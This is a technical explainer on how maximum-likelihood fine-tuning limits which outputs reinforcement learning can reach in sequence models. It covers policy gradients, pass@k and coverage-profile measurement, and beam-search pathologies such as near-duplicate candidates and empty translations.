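# Training sequence models against a black-box reward: how maximum likelihood narrows exploration and how to widen it

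## The task: a model trained to imitate, and a score to raise

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and writes another, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Machine translation was an early test of these models, which might take an English sentence and write a French one. Summarisers, speech recognisers and image captioners have the same form, as does a large language model answering a prompt.

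Developers usually train such a model in two stages. First they collect example outputs and adjust the model's parameters to make those examples more probable. Then they have the model write its own outputs, score them, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the Google Translate Research Team describes fine-tuning Gemma 3, a family of general language models, on translations by people and by a stronger model, then running reinforcement learning against several automatic measures of translation quality. On one of those measures, the largest model's average error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 over the two stages together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same two stages, in the same order, for the models behind ChatGPT.

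The second stage can learn only from outputs that have been produced. If the first stage produces a model that writes nearly the same few outputs every time, better ones may never be scored.

### Probability, one token at a time

At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) converts these into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, given an input $x$ and parameters $\theta$, is the product of the step-by-step probabilities:

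$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) sets the model up this way and adds a special token to mark the end of the output, so that the probabilities cover outputs of every length. It uses a type of recurrent network that has since become less common, but the formula is still used.

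Because token probabilities are multiplied, a sentence of twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of only about 0.12. A single improbable token is enough to make the whole output improbable. If a good translation needs an unusual third word, and the model gives that word a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole translation can't be more probable than that, however natural the rest is.

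Maximum-likelihood training minimises the negative log-probability of the example outputs, written $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, and training a pretrained language model on it is called supervised fine-tuning. At each step the network receives the example's earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*). The loss therefore splits into one prediction problem per token, and the method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

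The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the example. Raising that probability leaves less for other outputs, but how the model divides the remainder doesn't affect the loss. As Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) write in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, "all negative outputs are equally wrong", so a translation with one harmless synonym counts the same as gibberish. With one example per input, the loss reaches its minimum when the model puts all its probability on that example. A trained network seldom reaches this minimum because it shares parameters across inputs, so a phrase that suited one sentence also gains probability in similar ones. This spreads some probability over sensible alternatives, although the objective does not require it.

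### Rewards that return only a number

The scores that matter to a model's users are mostly black-box rewards, meaning that the trainer can submit a finished output and get a number back, but no gradient or explanation. The Heidelberg University tutorial *Taming Wild Reward Functions* gives two reasons why a reward may be black-box. Either nobody knows the function, as when people do the scoring, or the function has no usable derivative.

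Translation metrics are the classic case of the second kind. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference. As a tutorial from RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, points out, one can compute BLEU for any sentence but can't tell from the score how to change the sentence smoothly to improve it. Newer metrics are often neural networks. MetricX, one of the rewards in the TranslateGemma recipe, returns a value between 0 (best) and 25 (worst). Such a network has gradients, but they cannot pass through the discrete word choices in a sampled translation, so the trainer uses only the score. The recipe also has two rewards that mark faulty stretches of text, which is more information than a strict black box would provide.

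Unit tests do the same job for programs. A test runs the code and either passes or fails. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual rewards: 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or the fraction of tests it passes.

The score can also come from human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) considers a translation service whose users give one to five stars. The system produces one translation of each sentence and receives one rating, so the rating a different translation would have received is unknown. The ratings in that paper were simulated. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected real five-point ratings for 800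 translations, trained a second model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward, for a gain of more than one BLEU point. OpenAI has obtained a reward of this type on a far larger scale from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Raising the expected reward

Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The aim of the second stage is to maximise its average over inputs and over the model's own outputs:

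$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Improving $J$ by gradient steps might seem to require the gradient of $R$, which a black box does not provide. A short piece of algebra removes the need. For one input, $J$ is the sum over all outputs of $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The reward of a given output does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probability needs differentiating. And since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ by $p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum back into an average over the model's outputs:

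$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model). The right-hand side, computed from $N$ outputs sampled from the model, gives the basic algorithm REINFORCE. It is much like maximum likelihood, except that the sampled outputs replace the examples and each is weighted by its reward.

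In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average reward of other outputs for the same prompt. Outputs that score above the average become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the output reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. GRPO, now the most familiar variant for language models, samples a group of outputs per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

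The sum includes only the outputs that the model sampled, so an excellent but unsampled output contributes nothing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The estimated gradient is then zero unless the batch contains a correct answer.

Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes is a poor substitute for having a correct program in the sample. Li and colleagues compared this partial credit with all-or-nothing reward, using 16 samples per problem. Partial credit did give a richer signal, with three or more distinct reward values in 77.5% of the groups that had any differences in reward. But it hardly changed the trained model's performance. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GRPO solved 40.9% of test problems at the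 first attempt with partial credit, against 40.6% with all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per problem, partial credit did slightly worse, at 55.6% against 57.6%. They suggest that programs passing some of the tests are often no nearer to a correct one, so the updates from these programs pull in different directions and partly cancel.

### Learning from one's own outputs or from others'

Learning is on-policy if the outputs come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as an older copy, a different model, or a person. Li and colleagues trained strictly on-policy. They sampled 16 programs for each of 64 problems, made one update, and then drew new samples. Large training runs are usually less strict, because long answers take so long to generate that waiting for the last one leaves expensive hardware idle. Lambert describes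 systems that generate outputs and update the model at the same time, so the outputs always come from a slightly outdated model.

The standard correction for outputs from another source $q$ multiplies each term by the importance weight $p_\theta(y \mid x) / q(y \mid x)$. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that this keeps the estimate unbiased but can make it unstable when the two distributions diverge, so current algorithms clip or normalise the weight.

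On average, the correction recovers the gradient that on-policy sampling would have given, so the model's own probabilities again determine how much each output counts. Suppose a person supplies an excellent output that they would write half the time and the model would write one time in ten thousand. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Getting the model to learn such an output requires changing or dropping the weight, and the update then no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

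Maximum-likelihood training can be seen as off-policy learning without the importance weight. The outputs come from human translators, and RBC Borealis observes in its tutorial that they all have the top reward, so the reward drops out and leaves the log-likelihood. It also explains that this first stage can't be skipped, because a randomly initialised model would almost never write anything related to the input sentence and so would have no reward to learn from.

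### Four outputs

In this example, a single prompt has four possible outputs, and likelihood training has given the model the probabilities below. All the numbers are invented.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Contribution to expected reward | Average number of samples until it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.054 | 11 |
| C | 0.0099 | 0.2 | 0.00198 | 101 |
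| D | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The contributions add up to an expected reward of about 0.506. A model that always wrote D would score 1.0. If A was the training example, the likelihood loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.105. Swapping the probabilities of B and D would raise the expected reward to 0.542 but leave the loss unchanged.

A perfect search for the most probable outputs (beam search is the usual approximation) would return A, B and C first, in that order, so it does not help find D. The best of those three scores 0.6. Sampling eventually produces D. The chance of at least one D in $N$ draws is $1 - 0.9999^N$, which passes one half at about 6,900 draws. In a group of 16 draws the chance is 0.16%, so D would appear in roughly one visit to the prompt in 625.

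An ordinary group of 16 might contain fourteen copies of A and two of B. Subtracting the average of the other fifteen rewards from each reward gives about −0.013 for every A and +0.093 for every B, so the update moves probability from A to B. Over many such updates the expected reward climbs towards 0.6, and a plot of it would look like successful training. These updates don't change D's score inside the softmax, and its probability shifts a little only because the four probabilities must sum to one.

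The example makes the search look nearly hopeless, but it may understate a real model's chances in several ways. It has only one best output, while a programming problem has many correct programs, whose probabilities add up. A real model also trains on thousands of prompts rather than one, and what it learns on the easier ones may make D more probable on this one. Most importantly, the figure of 0.0001 is an assumption made for the example.

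The research literature tends to be more optimistic. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, recognized that a model with a very peaked distribution might present only its most probable outputs, but they expected sensible pretraining to ensure a reasonable balance between trying new outputs and repeating good ones. Huang and colleagues say a central premise of the field is that pretraining gives a model good coverage, meaning that the best outputs appear within a moderate number of samples. If that holds for a given model and task, D's probability is closer to one in ten than to one in ten thousand, and training with the plain policy gradient will sample D within a few groups. How closely does the four-output example resemble real models?

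## Measuring how much reward the model can already reach

The reward a model can already reach depends on the model and the task, but anyone who has the model and the reward function can estimate it before training starts. They sample many outputs for each prompt, score them all, and plot the best reward found against the number of outputs sampled, keeping the model's parameters fixed.

The prompts should be the ones intended for training, and the sampling settings should match those of the reinforcement stage, because these settings affect which outputs appear. Temperature divides the network's scores before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a model with 679 million parameters did best at temperature 0.2 when it had one attempt per problem,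 and at 0.8 when it had a hundred. They also used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. An output that includes a token discarded at some step can't appear, however many samples one draws.

Scoring many outputs is easy when the reward is a set of unit tests or an automatic metric, but harder when people have to rate them. The 800 rated translations that Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected would cover only eight outputs for each of 100 sentences.

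### From samples to a curve

For a reward that is either 1 or 0, the curve to plot is pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k outputs is correct. If a single output for prompt $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, all $k$ outputs fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Averaging over $m$ prompts gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The probabilities $p_i$ are unknown, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew $n = 200$ outputs per problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

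$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ outputs, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct one. Any $k$ of the samples have the same distribution as $k$ fresh ones, so the estimate is right on average. Substituting the observed success rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The function is concave, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. With one success in ten samples and $k=5$, substitution gives 0.41, while counting sets gives 0.50 because half of the possible sets of five include the one success.

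Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model in that paper, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

Translation metrics and star ratings return more than two values, and there the natural quantity is the expected best reward among $k$ outputs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the matching estimator. Sort the $n$ rewards from lowest to highest, $r_1 \le \dots \le r_n$, and compute

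$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,r_i$$

The weight on $r_i$ is the number of sets of $k$ in which the $i$-th output is the best.

A plateau in the expected best reward is weak evidence about rewards at values of $k$ beyond those plotted. For the four outputs of the earlier example, the expected best reward is 0.506 with one sample, 0.579 with 16 and 0.604 with 100, where the curve looks flat. A trainer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model can't do better than output B. The expected best reward rises to 0.638 with 1,000 samples and 0.853 with 10,000, because D has started to appear.

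### Best-of-N as a measurement

Best-of-N samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the score that picks the winner is also the score used for training, the average reward of best-of-N is the curve just described, and for a correct-or-not reward it equals pass@N. Best-of-N can also be used to answer users' questions, but the correct answer is then usually unavailable, so another method must pick the output. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a learned reward model picked the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The first pair of numbers is the relevant one for deciding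 whether the model produces correct answers that reinforcement learning can reinforce.

Large values of $k$ also admit lucky guesses, since a mathematics checker usually tests only the final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sample with valid reasoning. On the AIME, a much harder American school competition, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. Guesses therefore inflate the curve only slightly on these tests. They still count as successes during training, because they receive the same reward as real solutions.

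How far a curve climbs depends heavily on the model and the task. Brown and colleagues took 10,000 samples per problem from several small models. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. These models are old and weak by 2026 standards, but the Pythia results show that the optimistic and pessimistic views of coverage can both be right about the same model on different tasks.

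### Sorting the prompts

An average can't show which prompts will produce a learning signal. A model with a pass@1 of 50% might solve half the prompts every time and the rest never, or it might solve each prompt half the time. Its pass@8 would be 50% in the first case and 99.6% in the second.

The average curve can also be misleading, because a slow climb doesn't mean that every prompt is improving slowly. On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with $k$. The average success rate over many prompts often climbs much more slowly, with $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ falling as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the slow climb comes from a small fraction of prompts with extremely low success probabilities. With each tenfold increase in samples, the model solves another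 batch of these prompts.

It therefore helps to examine prompts one at a time. Suppose training uses groups of 8 rollouts and the measurement takes 1,024 samples per prompt. A prompt is already solved if a group of 8 usually contains a correct output. It is reachable with more samples if correct outputs appear in the measurement but rarely in a group of 8. It is out of reach at this sampling budget if all 1,024 samples fail. The table shows the arithmetic.

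| Chance that one output is correct | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 8 with successes and failures | Chance of a success in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100% | 7.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 10% |

With $p = 0.01$, only about 8% of groups contain a success, because $1 - 0.99^8 = 0.077$. In the other 92% every reward is 0, and so is the gradient. The trainer therefore generates about 100 outputs for this prompt, on average, to get one group with a nonzero gradient. Groups in which every output is correct also give a zero gradient once the trainer subtracts the average reward, so a prompt with $p = 0.99$ wastes as many outputs as one with $p = 0.01$.

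The label "out of reach" needs care, because a finite number of draws can't distinguish a prompt with a small probability of success from one with a probability of zero. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that, at 95% confidence, a prompt with no success in 1,024 independent draws could still have a success probability of up to about 0.29% (the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^{1024} = 0.05$). At that upper limit, about one in 43 groups of 8 draws would contain a success, which a long training run could well encounter.

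Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to sample where the results are most informative. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) direct each new sample to the hardest prompt so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. At large $k$, pass@k is nearly the same for success rates of 0.25 and 0.75 but very different for 0.001 and 0.0001. They also extrapolate to values of $k$ larger than the number of samples per prompt, where the standard estimator is undefined. Their method assumes that success probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and fits it to the counts of successes and attempts. With 10,000 samples in total, its predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of taking 10,000 samples per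 problem. One application they name is choosing a batch size large enough to get some successes on hard problems. The method assumes that every prompt has some chance of success, and it would have had nothing to fit for Pythia on CodeContests.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's starting probability of success determines what reinforcement learning can achieve, using a single AIME problem. The researchers trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the correct derivation before starting reinforcement learning. Under a correct-or-not reward, that copy quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. The test covers only one problem and one model, and it excludes any benefit from training on other prompts. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) note in *TailSFT* that what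 a model learns on easier prompts may carry over to harder ones, so the initial success probability determines only the signal available before such transfer.

A good measurement doesn't guarantee that training will succeed either. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can take exponentially long to converge even when the starting model has good coverage, because coverage may collapse during training. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution, doesn't rule this out.

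### The coverage profile

Success counts concern one particular reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that needs no reward, only a source of good outputs for comparison. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the source, perhaps an expert translator, produces $y$ for prompt $x$. The coverage profile of the model at scale $N$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \Pr_{x,\;y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

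This is the share of the source's outputs that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ or more, so a smaller value is better, despite the name.

If an expert chooses among the same four outputs and writes B half the time and D the other half, the model underweights both. It gives B a probability of 0.09, so it underweights B by a factor of 5.6. It underweights D by a factor of 5,000. The profile is therefore 1 for $N$ up to 5.6, one half from there up to 5,000, and 0 beyond.

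The scale $N$ corresponds to a number of samples. If the model gives an output at least $1/N$ of the expert's probability, then about $N$ draws from the model are as likely to find it as one draw from the expert. Chen, Huang and colleagues make this precise for rewards between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, best-of-N with $N \ge 2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples earns an average reward at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the expert's.

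The expert in the example has an average reward of 0.8. With $M$ just above 5,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the theorem guarantees a reward of 0.75 from about 30,000 samples, though about 4,700 would be enough here. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for every reward and every pair of distributions.

Conversely, for any model, expert and $N$, there is a correct-or-not reward on which best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. The proof uses a reward that is 1 for exactly those outputs that the model underweights by a factor of $2N$ or more. The model gives these outputs at most $1/(2N)$ of the probability that the expert gives them, so $N$ draws from the model find one at most half as often as a single draw from the expert does.

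A good profile is necessary only in the weak sense that some reward requires it, and real rewards are often easier to satisfy. The profile compares the probabilities of exact whole outputs, whereas a mathematics reward accepts any derivation that reaches the right answer. A model might give one expert's derivation almost no probability and still reach the same answer through thousands of others. For such tasks, Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest a profile over final answers, which is never larger than the ordinary one and may be much smaller.

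### Why cross-entropy can miss the tail

The loss that developers watch during supervised training is related to the profile, but only loosely. The KL divergence from the source to the model is the average, over the source's outputs, of $\log\big(q(y \mid x)/p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$. It differs from the cross-entropy loss by a constant that no model can change, so lowering one lowers the other. The bound is

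$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)}{\log(N/e)} \qquad \text{for } N > e$$

In the four-output example, the KL divergence is 5.1. At $N = 1{,}000$ the bound is 0.87, while the true value is 0.5. The bound improves very slowly as $N$ grows because it depends on $\log N$. Reducing it to a small value $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$ samples. The divergence also tends to grow with output length, because every token adds to it, so for a long answer the bound can be uninformative at any practical $N$.

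The loss averages log-ratios, while the profile measures how often the ratio is extreme. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in the tail. For example, one model might underweight every good output by a factor of 10, while another matches the source exactly on 90% of its outputs and underweights the remaining 10% by a factor of ten billion. Both have a KL divergence of 2.3. A few dozen samples from the first model will usually include a good output on any prompt. The second model will, in practice, never produce the outputs it underweights, so it will fail on any prompt that has no other correct outputs.

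Chen, Huang and colleagues produced a milder version of this in a small transformer. Each prompt described a network of numbered nodes arranged in layers, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a target. Every network had four valid paths, and a rule based on odd and even numbers selected one as the training example. In 90% of the networks the rule was to match the parity of the layer, and in the other 10% it was to do the opposite. A feature of the prompt indicated which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

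Over 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept improving, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. The best checkpoint came partway through training, when the model handled both kinds of network equally well. After that, it got better on the common kind and worse on the rare one. KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large $N$.

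An idealised calculation shows why the loss rewards this. If a model can't tell the two kinds of network apart, it has to split its probability between the two rules.

| Split between common and rare rule | KL divergence | Good outputs underweighted 5 times or more | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |

From the first row to the second, the loss and first-attempt accuracy improve, but pass@8 drops. The experiment was designed to bring out this conflict, using two incompatible rules and a cue beyond the model's ability. It does not measure how often ordinary fine-tuning data has this structure.

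### What maximum likelihood does cover

The main theorem of the same paper supports maximum likelihood. If some model in the family being trained can represent the data distribution, then with enough examples the maximum-likelihood model has a small coverage profile with respect to that data. This is because an example that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ lowers its log-likelihood by $\log N$ relative to the true distribution. A model that underweights many examples this badly has a lower likelihood on the training data than the true distribution does, so it can't be the maximum-likelihood model.

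The guarantee can hold even when the KL divergence is infinite. The divergence becomes infinite if an outcome is so rare that it never occurs in the training set and the fitted model gives it probability zero. The model then misses only that outcome, and its coverage of everything else may be excellent. Coverage also depends less on output length than the KL divergence does. In a second graph experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained on networks with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the path length, while coverage stayed the same.

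This result qualifies the claim that likelihood training narrows a model. For a single prompt with a single example, the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. Over a large and varied data set, however, it penalises a model for giving very low probability to anything the data contains, so training on the work of many translators encourages a model to keep many styles of translation within reach. The guarantee has two limits. It applies only to what the data distribution produces, so it doesn't cover outputs like D if nobody in the training data writes them. It also assumes a model family able to fit the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues construct a case without that assumption, in which one of two candidate models covers the data perfectly and maximum likelihood selects the other at least a quarter of the time, however large the data set. The first graph experiment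 also breaks this assumption, because the model couldn't fit both rules at once.

### What stands in for the profile

Computing the coverage profile requires the probability that the writer would have produced each exact sentence, which nobody can calculate for text written by people. That probability is available when the model is trained on the outputs of a teacher network whose probabilities are accessible. Otherwise, there are two substitutes to choose from.

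One of them compares candidate checkpoints on held-out examples. For each pair, it counts the examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability as the candidate does. It then selects the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that this tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than selection by KL divergence. It needs no reward or sampling, but it can only rank the checkpoints it is given, and these may all give too little probability to the same outputs.

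The more common substitute is pass@k at a large $k$. Malladi and colleagues use $k = 16$ to compare models before reinforcement learning. They recommend a $k$ close to the number of rollouts per prompt in training, because pass@k then directly estimates how often a prompt's rollouts will include a correct output. Each pass@k estimate applies to only one reward, but a trainer who keeps the samples can rescore them under another.

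## Generating candidates: why the most probable outputs may be poor

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-N, which scores N candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, either to show to a user or to use as a training example. The result can't be better than the best candidate in the set, so it depends heavily on how the candidates are generated. Translation systems have usually used beam search to find the outputs with the highest probability under the model. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as still common practice in the field, including with large language models.

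### Beam search and its near-duplicates

Beam search builds outputs from left to right and keeps k partial outputs at a time. At each step it extends every partial output with each promising next token, multiplies the output's probability by the new token's probability, and keeps the k most probable results. An output that has reached its end token stays in the set but is not extended. The search stops when the most probable output in the set is complete. With k = 1 this is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

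Suppose a model translates the German sentence *Es regnet seit gestern* with k = 3. The probabilities below are invented, and the *'s* in *It's* counts as a separate token.

| Step | Kept | Most probable of those dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It (0.60), The (0.20), Since (0.12) | |
| 2 | It has (0.36), It's (0.21), The rain (0.18) | Since yesterday (0.11) |
| 3 | It has been (0.29), It's been (0.19), It has rained (0.07) | The rain started (0.06), The rain began (0.06) |
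| 7 | It has been raining since yesterday. (0.19), It's been raining since yesterday. (0.13), It has been raining since yesterday (0.04) | It has rained since yesterday. (0.03) |

The final list contains the same translation three times, once in full, once with a contraction and once without its full stop. A translation metric would give all three almost the same score, so choosing the best of them gains almost nothing. Translations that begin with "The rain" have a total probability of 0.18, far more than "It has rained". They disappear at step 3 because this probability is split among several verbs, and no single continuation is probable enough to be kept.

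*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) reports the same pattern in real systems, where candidates often differ only by punctuation or small changes in word form. According to *Diverse Beam Search* (2016), this happens because most finished outputs extend a single high-scoring partial output.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's remedy is to rank the continuations of each partial output among themselves and subtract a penalty, γ times the rank, from each one's log-probability. At step 3 of the example, "It has rained" is the second-best continuation of "It has", so with γ = 0.5 its score is ln 0.07 − 1.0, or −3.66. "The rain started" is the best continuation of "The rain" and scores ln 0.06 − 0.5, or −3.31, which puts it in third place and keeps it in the beam.

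The rank penalty adds almost no computation. On film dialogue, with a beam of 10, it raised BLEU from 1.30 to 1.42 when the system returned the most probable reply. The added variety helped more when a second stage reranked the ten replies, partly by how well each one predicted the preceding lines. The penalty then raised BLEU from 1.88 to 2.21, and from 1.17 to 1.68 on long replies. All these scores are low because a line of dialogue has many acceptable replies. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) penalises overlapping word sequences instead of rank, and also produced more varied translations with little loss of BLEU.

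### Wider beams and empty translations

Increasing k might also give a better list. In translation, however, results get worse above a certain beam size, and reports differ on what that size is. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) puts it at 5 or 10, while *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found the best sizes mostly between 30 and 50 and attributed the decline at larger sizes mainly to shorter translations. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) tested a beam of 1,000 on Russian to English. BLEU was more than 20 points lower than with a beam of 10, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

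An empty translation can be more probable than a full one because its probability is that of the end token alone, while a full translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 40 tokens has a probability of 0.85, the full translation has a probability of about 0.0015, which is lower than that of an empty translation whose end token has a probability of 0.002. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step, because at least ten other first tokens are more probable. A wide beam keeps it, and it becomes the most probable candidate as the others grow longer and less probable.

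Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched without any limit on the beam and found the single most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token always lowers an output's probability, so their search could safely abandon any partial output that was already less probable than the best finished one.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Most probable output missed | Empty translations |
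|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, k = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search gives usable translations here because it often fails to find the most probable output. Even with k = 100, it missed that output for 53.6% of the sentences. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always the empty one. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences.

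The problem comes mostly from comparing outputs of different lengths. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne also ran the exact search with the length fixed to that of the human translation, and it scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search. So among translations of the right length, the more probable ones were good. The usual fix is to divide the log-probability by the length. With that change, the exact search scored 36.4, far better than without it but still below ordinary beam search.

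Bad training data can cause a similar problem. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard data sets, the target sentence was largely a copy of the source. A model trained on such data gives the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three copied words it continues copying almost with certainty. A wide beam keeps the improbable first word, and the rest of the copy then barely lowers the total probability. When they added copies to 1% of a clean training set, BLEU with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points.

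### The most probable translation is still improbable

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that these failures mostly show that the mode, the single most probable output, is a bad summary of what a model has learned, rather than that likelihood training produces bad models. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples covered 7% to 9% of the total probability for German on news text, and less than 1% on the test text for the other two languages, which have little training data. The translation found by beam search appeared among the samples for 44% to 49% of the German sentences and 5% to 8% of the others. The empty translation, when it appeared at all, made up about 1 in 1,000 samples. The samples also resembled human translations more closely than beam outputs did, in length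 and in most word statistics.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that one should judge a model by its whole distribution. But it focuses less on how little probability the mode has than on what causes bad modes and whether searches for likely outputs can still be made to work.

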